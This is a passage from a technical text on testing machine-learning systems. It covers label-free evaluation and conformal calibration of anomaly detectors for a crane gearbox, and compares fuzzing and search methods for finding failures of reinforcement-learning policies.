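An anomaly detector has a correct answer to find, so its testers want error rates and not just a tidy geometry. The detection rate is the share of abnormal cases that the detector flags, or one minus the miss rate. Let $\pi$ now stand for the share of cases that are abnormal, instead of a policy. The share of all cases that the detector flags is then

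$$\text{alarm rate} = \pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{false alarm rate}.$$

With unlabelled data, the tester can measure only one term in this equation, the alarm rate. Even if that rate is 2% and the tester somehow also knows that the false alarm rate is 1%, two terms remain unknown, and very different detectors fit the figures. The counts below are for the 120,000 recordings in one working year.

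| Detection rate | Share of abnormal cases | Abnormal recordings missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 0 | 51% |
| 50% | 2.0% | about 1,220 | 51% |
| 20% | 5.3% | about 5,050 | 53% |

Collecting more unlabelled recordings would give a more precise estimate of the 2%, but all three rows would still fit. Inspecting only the flagged cases hardly helps either, because about half the alarms are correct in every row. A detector that catches every fault and one that misses four in five differ almost entirely in the unflagged cases, which nobody has inspected.

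The equation does allow two useful conclusions. Since the detection rate can't exceed 100%, at least 1.0% of the cases must be abnormal. It is also possible to rank detectors. Rearranging the terms gives

$$\text{alarm rate} = \text{false alarm rate} + \pi \times (\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}).$$

If two detectors both have a false alarm rate of 1%, and one flags 2.0% of the unlabelled cases while the other flags 1.6%, the first detects more anomalies, whatever the proportion $\pi$ of anomalies in the data. This holds only if normal cases look the same in the unlabelled data as in the data used to measure false alarms. If the unlabelled recordings come from a colder month than the false-alarm data, the detector with more alarms may only be more sensitive to cold oil.

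When anomalies are rare, the comparison also needs a lot of data. If one case in 1,000 is abnormal, a difference of 20 percentage points in detection rate changes the alarm rate by only 0.02 percentage points. *AUCp* (2026) develops a score for choosing a detector from unlabelled validation data and tests it on seven data sets. The score is most useful in fields such as medical imaging, where abnormal cases may be fairly common.

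### Bounding the false alarm rate

The false alarm rate is much easier to control, because normal cases are plentiful. The tester sets aside $n$ normal recordings that played no part in training, called the calibration data, and computes their anomaly scores. A new recording then gets a conformal p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \ge s(X_{\text{new}})\}}{n + 1},$$

where $s$ is the anomaly score and the numerator counts the calibration recordings that score at least as high as the new one. The detector flags the recording when $p \le \alpha$, and the probability of flagging a normal recording is then at most $\alpha$.

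With 99 calibration recordings, a new one that scores higher than all of them gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/100, or 0.01. If four of them score at least as high, the p-value is 5/100. Without ties, a normal recording is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it comes top one time in a hundred. This guarantee on false alarms holds for any score, however bad. A detector that assigned random scores would also keep its false alarm rate at or below 1%, but it would detect only about 1% of the cracks.

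A false alarm rate of 1% is far too high for the crane, since it means about 1,200 unnecessary stops in a year's 120,000 recordings. To limit them to 12 a year, the engineers would have to set $\alpha$ to 0.0001. The detector could then flag a recording only if the smallest possible p-value were 0.0001 or lower, which would require at least 9,999 calibration recordings.

The calibration recordings and the new normal recording must also be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but recordings made a minute apart on a warm afternoon do not represent a cold morning. Normal wear also breaks the condition, because a healthy gearbox vibrates differently this year than it did last year. The engineers can recalibrate, but if they do so often enough, the detector may come to treat a slowly growing crack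 as normal.

Even with exchangeable data, the bound holds only on average over the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that this may not satisfy a tester who has only one set. With 99 calibration recordings and $\alpha = 0.01$, about 14% of calibration sets ($0.98^{99}$) lead to an actual false alarm rate above 2%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but using them means missing more anomalies.

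They also warn against treating p-values from one calibration set as independent. Fisher's test is a standard way to combine p-values to check whether a batch contains any outlier. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, and large numbers of both, its actual error rate is about 20% instead of the nominal 5%.

This assumes that the calibration data are clean. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) suggests using periods that engineers have confirmed as normal. For the gearbox, the absence of a broken tooth is not enough confirmation. But cracks don't heal, so if engineers open the gearbox at the end of the calibration period and find no crack, there was none during any of the earlier recordings. One careful inspection can therefore supply thousands of "no crack" labels.

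*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) examines what happens when a few outliers remain in the reference data. These usually score high, which raises the p-values of later cases. The false alarm rate falls below $\alpha$, but the detector also catches fewer real outliers. Suppose one of the 99 recordings came from a badly cracked tooth. A milder crack that scores below it can't get a p-value under 0.02, so a detector with $\alpha = 0.01$ will miss it.

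*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches a similar result and describes the method as one that "fails safe". That is fair in particle physics, where the worst mistake is to announce a discovery that isn't real. On a crane, this kind of failure is unsafe because contamination leads to missed cracks. Testers also can't always rely on getting fewer false alarms, because the false alarm rate can exceed $\alpha$ if the outliers score low or if they contaminated the training of the score itself.

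Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove outliers also removes unusual normal cases, which causes too many false alarms. Bashari and colleagues propose having an expert check the highest-scoring cases, perhaps 50 of them, and deleting only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments on real data, this improved detection while keeping false alarms under control.

### Choosing a detector by internal indices

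Conformal calibration sets the threshold of a detector but does not help choose the detector. Mass-volume and excess-mass curves are the best-known attempts to do that without labels. Both start from the idea that a good detector encloses most of the data in a small region, so that anomalies lie outside it. For a score $s$ that is high for normal cases, the curves are

$$MV_s(\alpha) = \min_u \ \text{Vol}(s \ge u) \ \text{ subject to } \ P(s \ge u) \ge \alpha,$$

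$$EM_s(t) = \max_u \ \bigl[P(s \ge u) - t\,\text{Vol}(s \ge u)\bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of data to enclose, not the limit on false alarms, and $\text{Vol}(s \ge u)$ is the volume of the region where the score is at least $u$. If one detector needs an interval 12 units wide to enclose 95% of the vibration levels and another needs 20, the first has the better mass-volume value. The excess mass subtracts $t$ from the enclosed share for each unit of volume. With $t = 0.02$, the two intervals score 0.95 − 0.24 = 0.71 and 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, so the first detector is also better on this measure.

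Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, tested the excess-mass and mass-volume criteria on 12 labelled data sets with three detectors, which gave 36 pairwise comparisons. He computed both criteria without the labels and used the labels only to determine which detector was better. In the 33 comparisons where two standard label-based measures agreed, the excess-mass criterion picked the same winner 27 times (82%) and the mass-volume criterion 25 times (76%), compared with about half for guessing.

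The clearest failure was on the wilt data set, where the excess-mass criterion ranked the three detectors in the exact reverse of their correct order. The detector it ranked first was worse than chance at separating anomalies from normal cases. Goix suspects that the anomalies were clustered near the normal data rather than far out in the tails. Readings from an early crack may well be close to normal in the same way. Volumes are also hard to estimate with more than about eight measurements per case, so for larger data sets Goix averaged the criterion over random groups of five measurements.

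A much larger comparison, *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging. Ma and colleagues trained 297 models, which were eight detection algorithms with many different settings, on each of 39 data sets. Each of seven families of label-free methods then chose a model for every data set. Three of these families judge each model by itself, and four look for models that agree with the others. Ma and colleagues used the labels only afterwards, to compute the average precision, which is high when the true anomalies are near the top of a model's ranking. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the data sets.

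| Way of choosing the model | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| At random from all 297 | 0.342 |
| Excess mass | 0.322 |
| IREOS: how easily the flagged points separate from the rest | 0.335 |
| Best of the cluster-quality scores, such as compactness | 0.354 |
| Best of the agreement methods | 0.404 |
| Isolation forest with random settings | 0.399 |

None of the methods that judge models individually did significantly better than choosing a model at random. This includes the cluster-quality scores, even though they were given the true number of outliers, which a tester would not know. The agreement methods did beat random choice, but they did not beat always using isolation forest, a fast algorithm that flags points that a few random cuts separate from the rest. On a typical data set, isolation forest only performed about as well as the 84th best of the 297 models, which left plenty of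 room for improvement.

Ma and colleagues' result for excess mass does not directly refute Goix, because they measured the length of an interval of scores, while Goix measured the volume of a region of the data, and the two measures can rank detectors differently. Their study also had many more similar models to separate. Still, it gives no reason to trust either criterion with a safety decision. Agreement between detectors can also mislead, because if most of the candidates miss early cracks, the one that catches them will look wrong.

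More recent papers have not overturned this finding. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that existing selection methods have limited benefit, and proposes choosing detectors by how well they performed on data with the same type of anomaly. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) still describes label-free selection as an open problem for machine sounds.

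Published results can make the problem look closer to solved than it is. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) acknowledges that its "unsupervised" detectors are not fully unsupervised, because their settings were chosen with the help of labels. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), on anomalies in graphs, recommends that researchers report which data they used to choose the final version of a detector and mark any result for which they used the test labels. Buyers should ask suppliers for the same information, since a supplier's detection rate may depend on labels that won't be available in the factory.

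### Injected faults

Testers who have no real anomalies can create some. The crane's engineers could reuse the artificial knocks from their metamorphic tests and measure the detection rate at each volume. They could also run a gearbox with a deliberately notched tooth on a test bench. This costs more, but they would not have to guess what a damaged tooth sounds like.

*Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026) shows that the severity of artificial faults affects how useful they are for choosing a detector. The researchers generated artificial defects on images of parts and used them to choose a detector for each kind of part. They then measured regret, the performance gap between the chosen detector and the best one on real defects. They measured performance as the probability that a defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a sound one. Using the best single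 detector for every kind of part, which they could identify only with real test data, gave an average regret of 0.029. Choosing with mild artificial defects reduced it to 0.016, but moderate and severe defects reduced it only to about 0.025. Most detectors catch obvious defects, so testing on them gives little information about which detectors are better.

Choosing between detectors is easier than predicting how well one will work. In the same paper, a detector for water turbine buckets did very well on synthetic defects, with a probability of 0.98, but there were no images of real defects in service to check it against. In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), which has such a check, models usually scored perfectly on a validation set with known and synthetic anomalies but sometimes did poorly on anomalies of unknown types. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach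 for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which tests detectors on sounds inside electric vehicles, warns that they may likewise do poorly on real faults that differ from the injected ones.

Failing an injected-fault test is stronger evidence about a detector than passing one. A detector that misses a loud artificial knock is unlikely to catch a quiet real one, but a 95% detection rate applies only to the faults the engineers thought of.

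### Inspecting a random sample

*Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) describes expert judgement as the most faithful evaluation of anomaly detectors, but says that most researchers use substitutes because experts are expensive. Testers can often afford to have experts judge a small, properly chosen sample. To estimate the miss rate on real faults, they should draw cases at random from both the flagged and unflagged groups. Checking only the 50 highest scores, as in the method for cleaning calibration data, would not reveal faults with low scores.

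Let $A$ be the alarm rate, $v$ the share of flagged cases that turn out to be abnormal, and $m$ the share of unflagged cases that are abnormal. The detection rate is

$$D = \frac{A v}{A v + (1 - A)\, m} .$$

For the gearbox detector, a case should be one gearbox at one inspection, because recordings made a minute apart are of the same teeth and cracks. Suppose the crane's manufacturer has installed the detector on several thousand cranes. It flags 2% of the gearboxes, and inspections find cracks in half of those, so $Av$ is 1%. To claim a detection rate of at least 90%, the manufacturer has to show that $m$ is at most 0.113%.

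If $m$ were exactly that high, the probability of finding no crack in $n$ randomly chosen unflagged gearboxes would be $(1 - m)^n$. The manufacturer needs enough inspections to bring this probability below 5%. The table gives the number of inspections needed for several claims if the inspectors find no crack.

| Claimed detection rate | Highest acceptable $m$ | Unflagged gearboxes to open |
|---|---|---|
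| At least 20% | 4.08% | 72 |
| At least 50% | 1.02% | 293 |
| At least 80% | 0.26% | 1,173 |
| At least 90% | 0.11% | 2,641 |

A sample of about 300 can thus distinguish a mediocre detector from a terrible one, but a strong claim requires thousands of inspections. Good detectors can fail the test too. If a detector catches 95% of cracks, a sample of 2,641 would contain about 1.4 missed cracks on average, and would contain none only about a quarter of the time. After finding a crack, the manufacturer needs a larger sample to support the 90% claim.

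Some of these inspections may be nearly free, because technicians already open gearboxes at scheduled overhauls. They should record what they find whether or not the detector raised an alarm. But gearboxes due for an overhaul are older than average, so the miss rate will apply only to older gearboxes unless the manufacturer also opens a random selection of newer ones.

The manufacturer can also inspect a larger share of the unflagged gearboxes that scored close to the threshold, where missed cracks are more likely. If technicians open one in five of these and one in 100 of the rest, each crack they find near the threshold counts as 5 missed cracks and each crack elsewhere as 100. The estimate is unbiased as long as every unflagged gearbox has some chance of being selected. If the manufacturer skipped the lowest-scoring gearboxes to save money, the estimate would omit any cracks in them.

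A factory with a single crane can't carry out a study of this size. Opening the gearbox at random times a few times a year will never establish a detection rate of 90%. The factory's engineers have to rely on the manufacturer's data from other cranes, on tests with damaged gears, and on regular inspections frequent enough to find a crack before the tooth breaks, even when the detector has raised no alarm.

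## Searching for a policy's failures in simulation

A tester with a simulator can let a policy fail thousands of times without hurting anyone, but a well-trained policy rarely fails. If the delivery vehicle had a fault that appeared in one mission out of 10,000, a tester would need to run about 30,000 random missions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Search methods try to find failures sooner by using earlier runs, or knowledge of the task, to choose the next test.

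### Setting up a search

The tester first decides what the search may vary. For the delivery vehicle, the positions of the vehicle, goal, obstacle and eight unsafe zones already make 22 numbers. For a walking robot, the search might vary the terrain, and for a car, the traffic and weather. The tester has to set the limits on these numbers carefully, because if they allow the vehicle to start inside the obstacle, the search will readily report that as a failure.

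The search also needs an objective, a number that shows how close a run came to failure. Pass and fail results alone can't guide the search when nearly every run passes. The robustness margin of a safety rule suits this purpose, but most published tools use the total reward, even though it can be a poor measure of safety. The tester then picks a method for choosing the next test and a stopping rule, which in much of the research is a 12-hour time limit.

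### Mutating starting states

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. MDPFuzz, by Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022), applies this to policies. Its inputs are starting states, called seeds in fuzzing.

1. Run the policy from random starting states, typically for two hours, and store these states with their total rewards.
2. Move each seed slightly, run the policy again, and measure how much the total reward changes. This gives the seed's energy.
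3. Pick a seed at random, favouring those with high energy, and mutate it by adding a small random change.
4. Run the policy from the mutated seed. If it crashes, save the seed as a failure.
5. If it does not crash, keep the mutated seed for later rounds when its reward is lower than its parent's or its states are unlike earlier ones.
6. Return to step 3 until the time runs out.

If $R(s)$ is the total reward from seed $s$ and $\delta$ is the small change in step 2, the energy is

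$$\text{energy}(s) = \frac{|R(s+\delta) - R(s)|}{\lVert \delta \rVert} .$$

If moving the obstacle by a centimetre changes the delivery vehicle's reward by 5 for one seed and by 0.1 for another, MDPFuzz picks the more sensitive seed 50 times as often.

MDPFuzz recognises unfamiliar states in step 5 by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the states it has already encountered. This can be very slow. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) had to switch the model off for a simulated humanoid robot because it took 553 seconds per test, so the 2,000 preparatory tests would have taken more than 12 days.

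The mixture model may not help. In a 2024 replication study, Mazouni and colleagues rewrote MDPFuzz, added three tasks to the original four, and found that the tool did better without the model in most cases. Lin and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the model is effective but slow, which is more favourable than the study's own conclusion.

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, introduced CureFuzz, which measures novelty more cheaply. It uses two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for each state the policy visits. Predictions are good for familiar kinds of state and bad for new ones, so the average prediction error over an episode serves as a novelty score. A seed's energy is

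$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma d ,$$

where $r$ is the total reward, $i$ is the novelty score, and $d$ is how far the final state moves when the seed changes slightly. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each part. CureFuzz thus favours seeds with low reward, unfamiliar states or unstable outcomes.

SeqDivFuzz also favours variety, but does so by stopping episodes that look repetitive before they finish. A network compares the states of each running episode with those of earlier ones. Stopping early saves simulation time, but the comparison takes time too.

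### Recombining episodes

STARLA, the method proposed in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, works on whole episodes instead of starting states. It needs the policy's Q-values, which estimate the return from each action. STARLA groups states with similar Q-values and represents each episode as a row of ones and zeros that shows which groups the episode visited. It then trains a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on episodes with known outcomes to predict the probability of a fault from such a row.

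A genetic algorithm then improves a population of episodes over many generations. It cuts two episodes at states from the same group and joins the start of one to the end of the other. It also alters states partway through an episode and lets the policy continue from there. It keeps episodes with a low reward, a high predicted probability of a fault, or states in which the policy hardly prefers one action to another.

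The predictor lets STARLA evaluate many candidate episodes without running them, but a joined episode may be impossible. Two arrangements of the delivery vehicle and its obstacle can have similar Q-values and still be half a metre apart, and the vehicle can't jump from one to the other. STARLA therefore has to replay its final episodes from the start and discard those that do not happen as predicted.

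### Boundary states

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) presents a way to find dangerous situations without using the policy. A program tries sequences of actions until one completes the task. Whenever a sequence ends in failure, the program goes back to the last state from which another action can still avoid the failure, which the paper calls a boundary state. For the delivery vehicle, this might be the last point at which turning still prevents a collision.

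The tester then places the policy a few steps before each boundary state and counts how often it fails. These failures are avoidable, because the program has already found a way through. The boundary states also stay valid after retraining, since they depend on the environment, not the policy. But the tester may count failures in situations that the policy would never reach on its own.

The method requires a simulator that can save and restore any state, and a task that a program can solve by trial and error. Tappler and colleagues demonstrated it on the video game Super Mario Bros. A simulation of a car in dense traffic would be much harder to search this way.

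### Five fuzzers under the same conditions

The papers that introduced these tools used different tasks and baselines, and some did not compare their tools with random testing. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers and random testing on the same policies and hardware, with the same 12-hour limit, and repeated every run five times.

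They chose policies that seldom fail. On 1,000 random configurations, the policy failed 1.1% of the time in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker, which simulates a two-legged robot, and 7.2% in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The fuzzers could change only the starting position in MountainCar, 15 numbers that describe the terrain in BipedalWalker, and 63 numbers for the route, weather and traffic in CARLA. A run counted as a failure, or "crash", if the MountainCar policy took more than 200 steps to climb the hill, if the walker fell within 300 steps, or if the CARLA car collided or did not arrive within 200 steps.

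The table gives the average number of crashes, with the percentage of tests that produced one in brackets.

| Method | How it chooses tests | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | At random | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | Mutates sensitive seeds | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | Looks for failures with different behaviour | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
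| G-Model | Generates unusual inputs with a diffusion model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | Favours low reward and unfamiliar states | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | Cuts repetitive episodes short | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

The version of MDPFuzz updated after the replication study found the most crashes on every task, but it beat random testing by only 2% on MountainCar. Random testing came second on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, ahead of four tools designed to improve on it.

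Speed accounts for much of this. In 12 hours, random testing ran about 445,000 BipedalWalker episodes, while SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400. But three of the five fuzzers also found fewer crashes per test on BipedalWalker than random testing did, which speed does not explain. Their guidance either steered them away from crashes or gave them no useful direction.

CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds on BipedalWalker and found exactly 1,000 crashes in all five runs, so it probably dropped each seed after one crash. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so aggressively that both finished searching within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker, leaving part of their time unused. Changing the rule for discarding seeds might improve their results considerably.

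The original test of CureFuzz had the opposite result, with CureFuzz finding 658 crashes on BipedalWalker and MDPFuzz finding 126. That test used the older MDPFuzz, which still had its slow mixture model. He et al. measured 0.970 seconds for MDPFuzz's analysis and 0.011 seconds for CureFuzz's. A ranking of fuzzers can therefore depend as much on the software version as on the underlying method.

The CARLA results are much less certain than the others. The standard deviation was 55% of the mean across the five MDPFuzz runs and 68% across the QDFuzz runs, so the gap between 291 and 195 could easily be due to chance. CARLA is also slow, with only about 2,000 tests in 12 hours.

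### The validity check

Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if an independently trained policy completed the same test. The second policy's success shows that the crash was avoidable, so this rule excludes crashes that a fuzzer causes by generating impossible terrain. The second policies had failed 2.5% of random tests in CARLA and none in MountainCar or BipedalWalker.

The check discards impossible tests, but like the panel of policies that Betten and colleagues used, it also discards tests of weaknesses that the checker and the tested policy share. If the tested policy failed every random configuration that the CARLA checker failed, the check would remove about a third of the tested policy's failures on random configurations. The actual loss seems to be smaller, because 6.6% of random tests counted as valid crashes and the policy's raw failure rate was 7.2%. The loss may be larger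 for a fuzzer that concentrates on hard configurations.

This strictness is sensible for comparing fuzzers, since the same rule discards crashes from all of them, but a tester judging a car's safety should keep the discarded tests.

### Counting different failures

Many crashes may come from a single weakness. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if the starting state or the trajectory differs, so a fuzzer can add to the count by moving the starting state of an earlier crash by a millimetre.

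They therefore also clustered the crashes, once by input and once by the policy's behaviour, and counted the clusters that each fuzzer reached. They conclude that SeqDivFuzz finds the most varied crashes, but the evidence is weak. SeqDivFuzz reached the most input clusters on average on MountainCar (2.8) and BipedalWalker (8.0), but CureFuzz reached the most on CARLA (12.0, against 10.0 for SeqDivFuzz). None of the differences in input variety was statistically significant over the three tasks. For behaviour, SeqDivFuzz belonged to the less varied group. Its crashes on BipedalWalker fell into only 2 behavioural clusters, compared with 16.4 for QDFuzz and 15.8 for random testing.

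MDPFuzz found the most crashes on CARLA, but they also fell into only 2 behavioural clusters. Kang and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which needs at least two clusters. The many cluster counts of exactly 2.0 may therefore reflect this minimum, and the crashes may have had no clear groups.

The fuzzers hardly ever found crashes from the same starting states, and Kang and colleagues recommend combining several tools. The advice is reasonable, but the low overlap supports it less than it appears to, because two fuzzers can find the same weakness from starting states that differ only in the third decimal place.

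Retraining the policy on each set of crashes is a more practical way to compare them. Kang and colleagues did this on BipedalWalker. After they retrained the policy on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes in a second search, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more. Training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes was the only repair that reduced the number of crashes that each of the six methods found, by between 2.0% and 79.5%, even though SeqDivFuzz had found just 85 crashes. This is the best evidence that its crashes are useful, regardless of the clustering results.

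The results were less encouraging on the 1,000 random configurations from the start of the study. The original policy failed 16 of them. After the QDFuzz repair it failed 19, because the repair fixed 12 old failures but introduced 15 new ones. The repair with MDPFuzz's crashes fixed 12 and introduced 9. These numbers are too small to show that either repair changed the failure rate, but they do show that a repaired policy needs a full new test, not only a repeat of the search that exposed its faults.

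### Finding the first failure

Reward is least useful for guiding the search when the policy is very good. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole for up to 500 steps, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, so a fuzzer cannot use reward to identify which of two successful episodes came closer to failure.

Lin and colleagues propose using knowledge of the task instead. For each number that may vary, the tester names the value that should make the task hardest. For the delivery vehicle, these might be the longest distance to the goal and an obstacle directly in between. Their method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), starts near these values and then places each new test as far as possible from its nearest earlier test. Suppose one number can run from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes at or near 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, because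 the midpoint of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its nearest. If the hardest value lies in the middle of the range, a simple transformation moves the early tests there. PRT doesn't need access to the policy's rewards or states.

Lin and colleagues compared the average number of tests, over 20 repetitions, needed to find one failure. The policies were much stronger than those in the Kang study, with failure rates between 0.06% and 0.23%. The humanoid robot had to keep walking for 1,000 steps.

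| Method | CartPole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search (QDFuzz) | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

PRT needed less than half as many tests as random testing on every task. All four of the other methods did worse than random testing on CartPole and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander the reward was misleading because some safe landings from easy starts earned little. In MountainCar, however, low-reward successes surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz found a failure in 96 tests. PRT was slower there because the guess for the hardest start was the valley floor, and the failures were slightly to the right of it.

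The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fuzzers. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz first received 2,000 random starting states that the policy had passed, and the table does not count the runs used to find them. In CartPole, collecting 2,000 passes would normally also turn up four or five failures, which a real tester would have stopped to look at. On the humanoid, PRT's advantage over CureFuzz and the quality-diversity search was also not statistically significant.

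Lin and colleagues plotted the failures of policies trained by several algorithms. Most failures formed solid blocks in the regions the researchers had expected to be difficult, but others were isolated points elsewhere. Testers can use their knowledge of the task to find the blocks quickly, but to find the isolated failures they need to run enough tests and spread them evenly.

### Predicting failures before running them

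Some tests, such as those on a physical robot, are impractical to run thousands of times. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by predicting the outcomes of most of them. Its tool, DreamTest, uses the log of the policy's training to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode unfolds. Given a new starting configuration, the model repeatedly predicts the policy's next action, the state that follows, and whether the episode ends there in failure, until the predicted episode is over. DreamTest averages the predictions over several such episodes, then runs the simulator only on the configurations that seem most likely to cause a failure.

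Each method in the experiment could propose 50 configurations. With ten world models combined, DreamTest's best search found an average of 14.5 new failures in a car-parking task, 21.5 in a humanoid task and 12.2 in DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car. The best competing predictors, which predict the outcome directly from the configuration, found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 respectively. The difference on the humanoid task could be due to chance.

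MDPFuzz and random testing found fewer than one new failure in 50 tests on parking and DonkeyCar. The DonkeyCar result is puzzling because the policy failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks that Xu and colleagues reran, or about six in every 50. The random tracks were probably easier than the logged ones, so it is uncertain how much better DreamTest is than random testing.

These results are consistent with MDPFuzz's success in the Kang study, where it had 12 hours, enough for 359,000 runs of BipedalWalker. The methods compared with DreamTest had 50 runs. If a simulated episode takes a fraction of a second, a tester should start with random testing and a fast fuzzer. If an episode takes minutes or puts a real machine at risk, training a world model for an hour or more is worthwhile.

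Xu and colleagues also give two warnings about how researchers score such searches. The first is that each pass or fail in the training log reflects the policy at that point in training, not the finished policy. When they reran the logged configurations with the finished policy, 2% of the outcomes changed in the parking task, 8% in the humanoid task and 10% in DonkeyCar. Failures are rare in the parking task, so although only 2% of its outcomes changed, about 60% of the recorded failures had become passes. A predictor scored against the old log would get credit for predicting failures that the finished policy no longer produces.

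A search that starts from known failures can also mislead testers by simply returning those failures. In DonkeyCar, a genetic search guided by DreamTest reported an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33 were exact copies of logged failures. Only 3.8 were new, and nearly all of those belonged to one behavioural cluster. Xu and colleagues therefore count a failure only if its configuration differs from every logged failure after rounding to four decimal places. Under this rule, a failure that barely differs from a logged one still counts as new, so testers should also check which behavioural clusters the new failures belong to.

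### Deciding when to stop

Grouping failures by cause and tracking how often a new group appears is a more useful way to decide when to stop the search than setting a time limit or waiting for crashes to run out. A 12-hour limit makes experiments comparable, but it has nothing to do with safety. Waiting until the search finds no more crashes does not work because a mutated copy of an old crash usually counts as another crash.

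For random tests, there is a simple estimate of what is still missing, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The probability that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is roughly

$$\frac{\text{kinds of failure seen exactly once}}{\text{number of tests}} .$$

If 10,000 random missions of the delivery vehicle reveal 12 kinds of failure, and three of these occurred only once, the next mission has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of revealing another kind. This estimate is not valid for a fuzzer, which chooses its tests based on earlier results. For the same reason, a fuzzer's crash count cannot be converted directly into a failure rate.

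Programmers have long used coverage to decide when to stop testing ordinary software, because a test can't expose a fault in a line of code that never runs. Neuron coverage applies the idea to neural networks by measuring the share of artificial neurons whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test. But such a network has no equivalent of an unexecuted line, since every input passes through all of it. A single mission of 250 steps may be enough to activate most neurons. Neuron coverage also doesn't measure when neurons activate, so it can be the same for a vehicle that brakes in time and one that brakes half a second late. Kang and colleagues cite a preliminary study of neuron coverage in reinforcement learning among the evidence that coverage has little connection with finding crashes.

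State coverage is closer to what a tester cares about. He and colleagues divide the range of each variable into bins, which turns the set of possible states into a grid, and count the cells that the tests have reached. But with only five bins for each of the delivery vehicle's 22 coordinates, the grid has about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ cells, and a million missions could reach at most one in ten million of them.

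Higher state coverage also doesn't guarantee finding more failures. In a game where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, CureFuzz covered 0.059% of the cells and found 85 crashes, while G-Model covered 0.021% and found 185, most of them near the edges of the playing area. A more practical choice is a small grid over a few quantities that matter for safety, such as the vehicle's speed, distance from the obstacle and remaining energy. Empty cells show which situations are still untested, but a full grid doesn't show that the policy handles those situations well.

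### Planting faults in training

Mutation testing is a more direct check on a set of tests, because the tester plants a fault and sees whether the tests find it. For a policy, the natural place to plant the fault is the training set-up, where developers make their mistakes. To learn what those mistakes are, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, first examined 2,787 posts and code changes from GitHub and Stack Exchange and sorted the real faults among them into 48 types.

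| Category | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Reward function | The agent receives a reward only at the end of the episode |
| Training process | Every training episode starts from the same state |
| Environment set-up | The state omits information that the agent needs |
| Exploration | The agent stops trying new actions too early |
| Replay buffer | The store of past experience is too small or too large |
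| Network updates | The program updates the network too rarely |
| Regularisation | The term that encourages varied actions has the wrong weight |
| Inference | A policy trained to act randomly must act deterministically in use |

The delivery vehicle has a fault of the third type, since its controller is not told how much energy remains.

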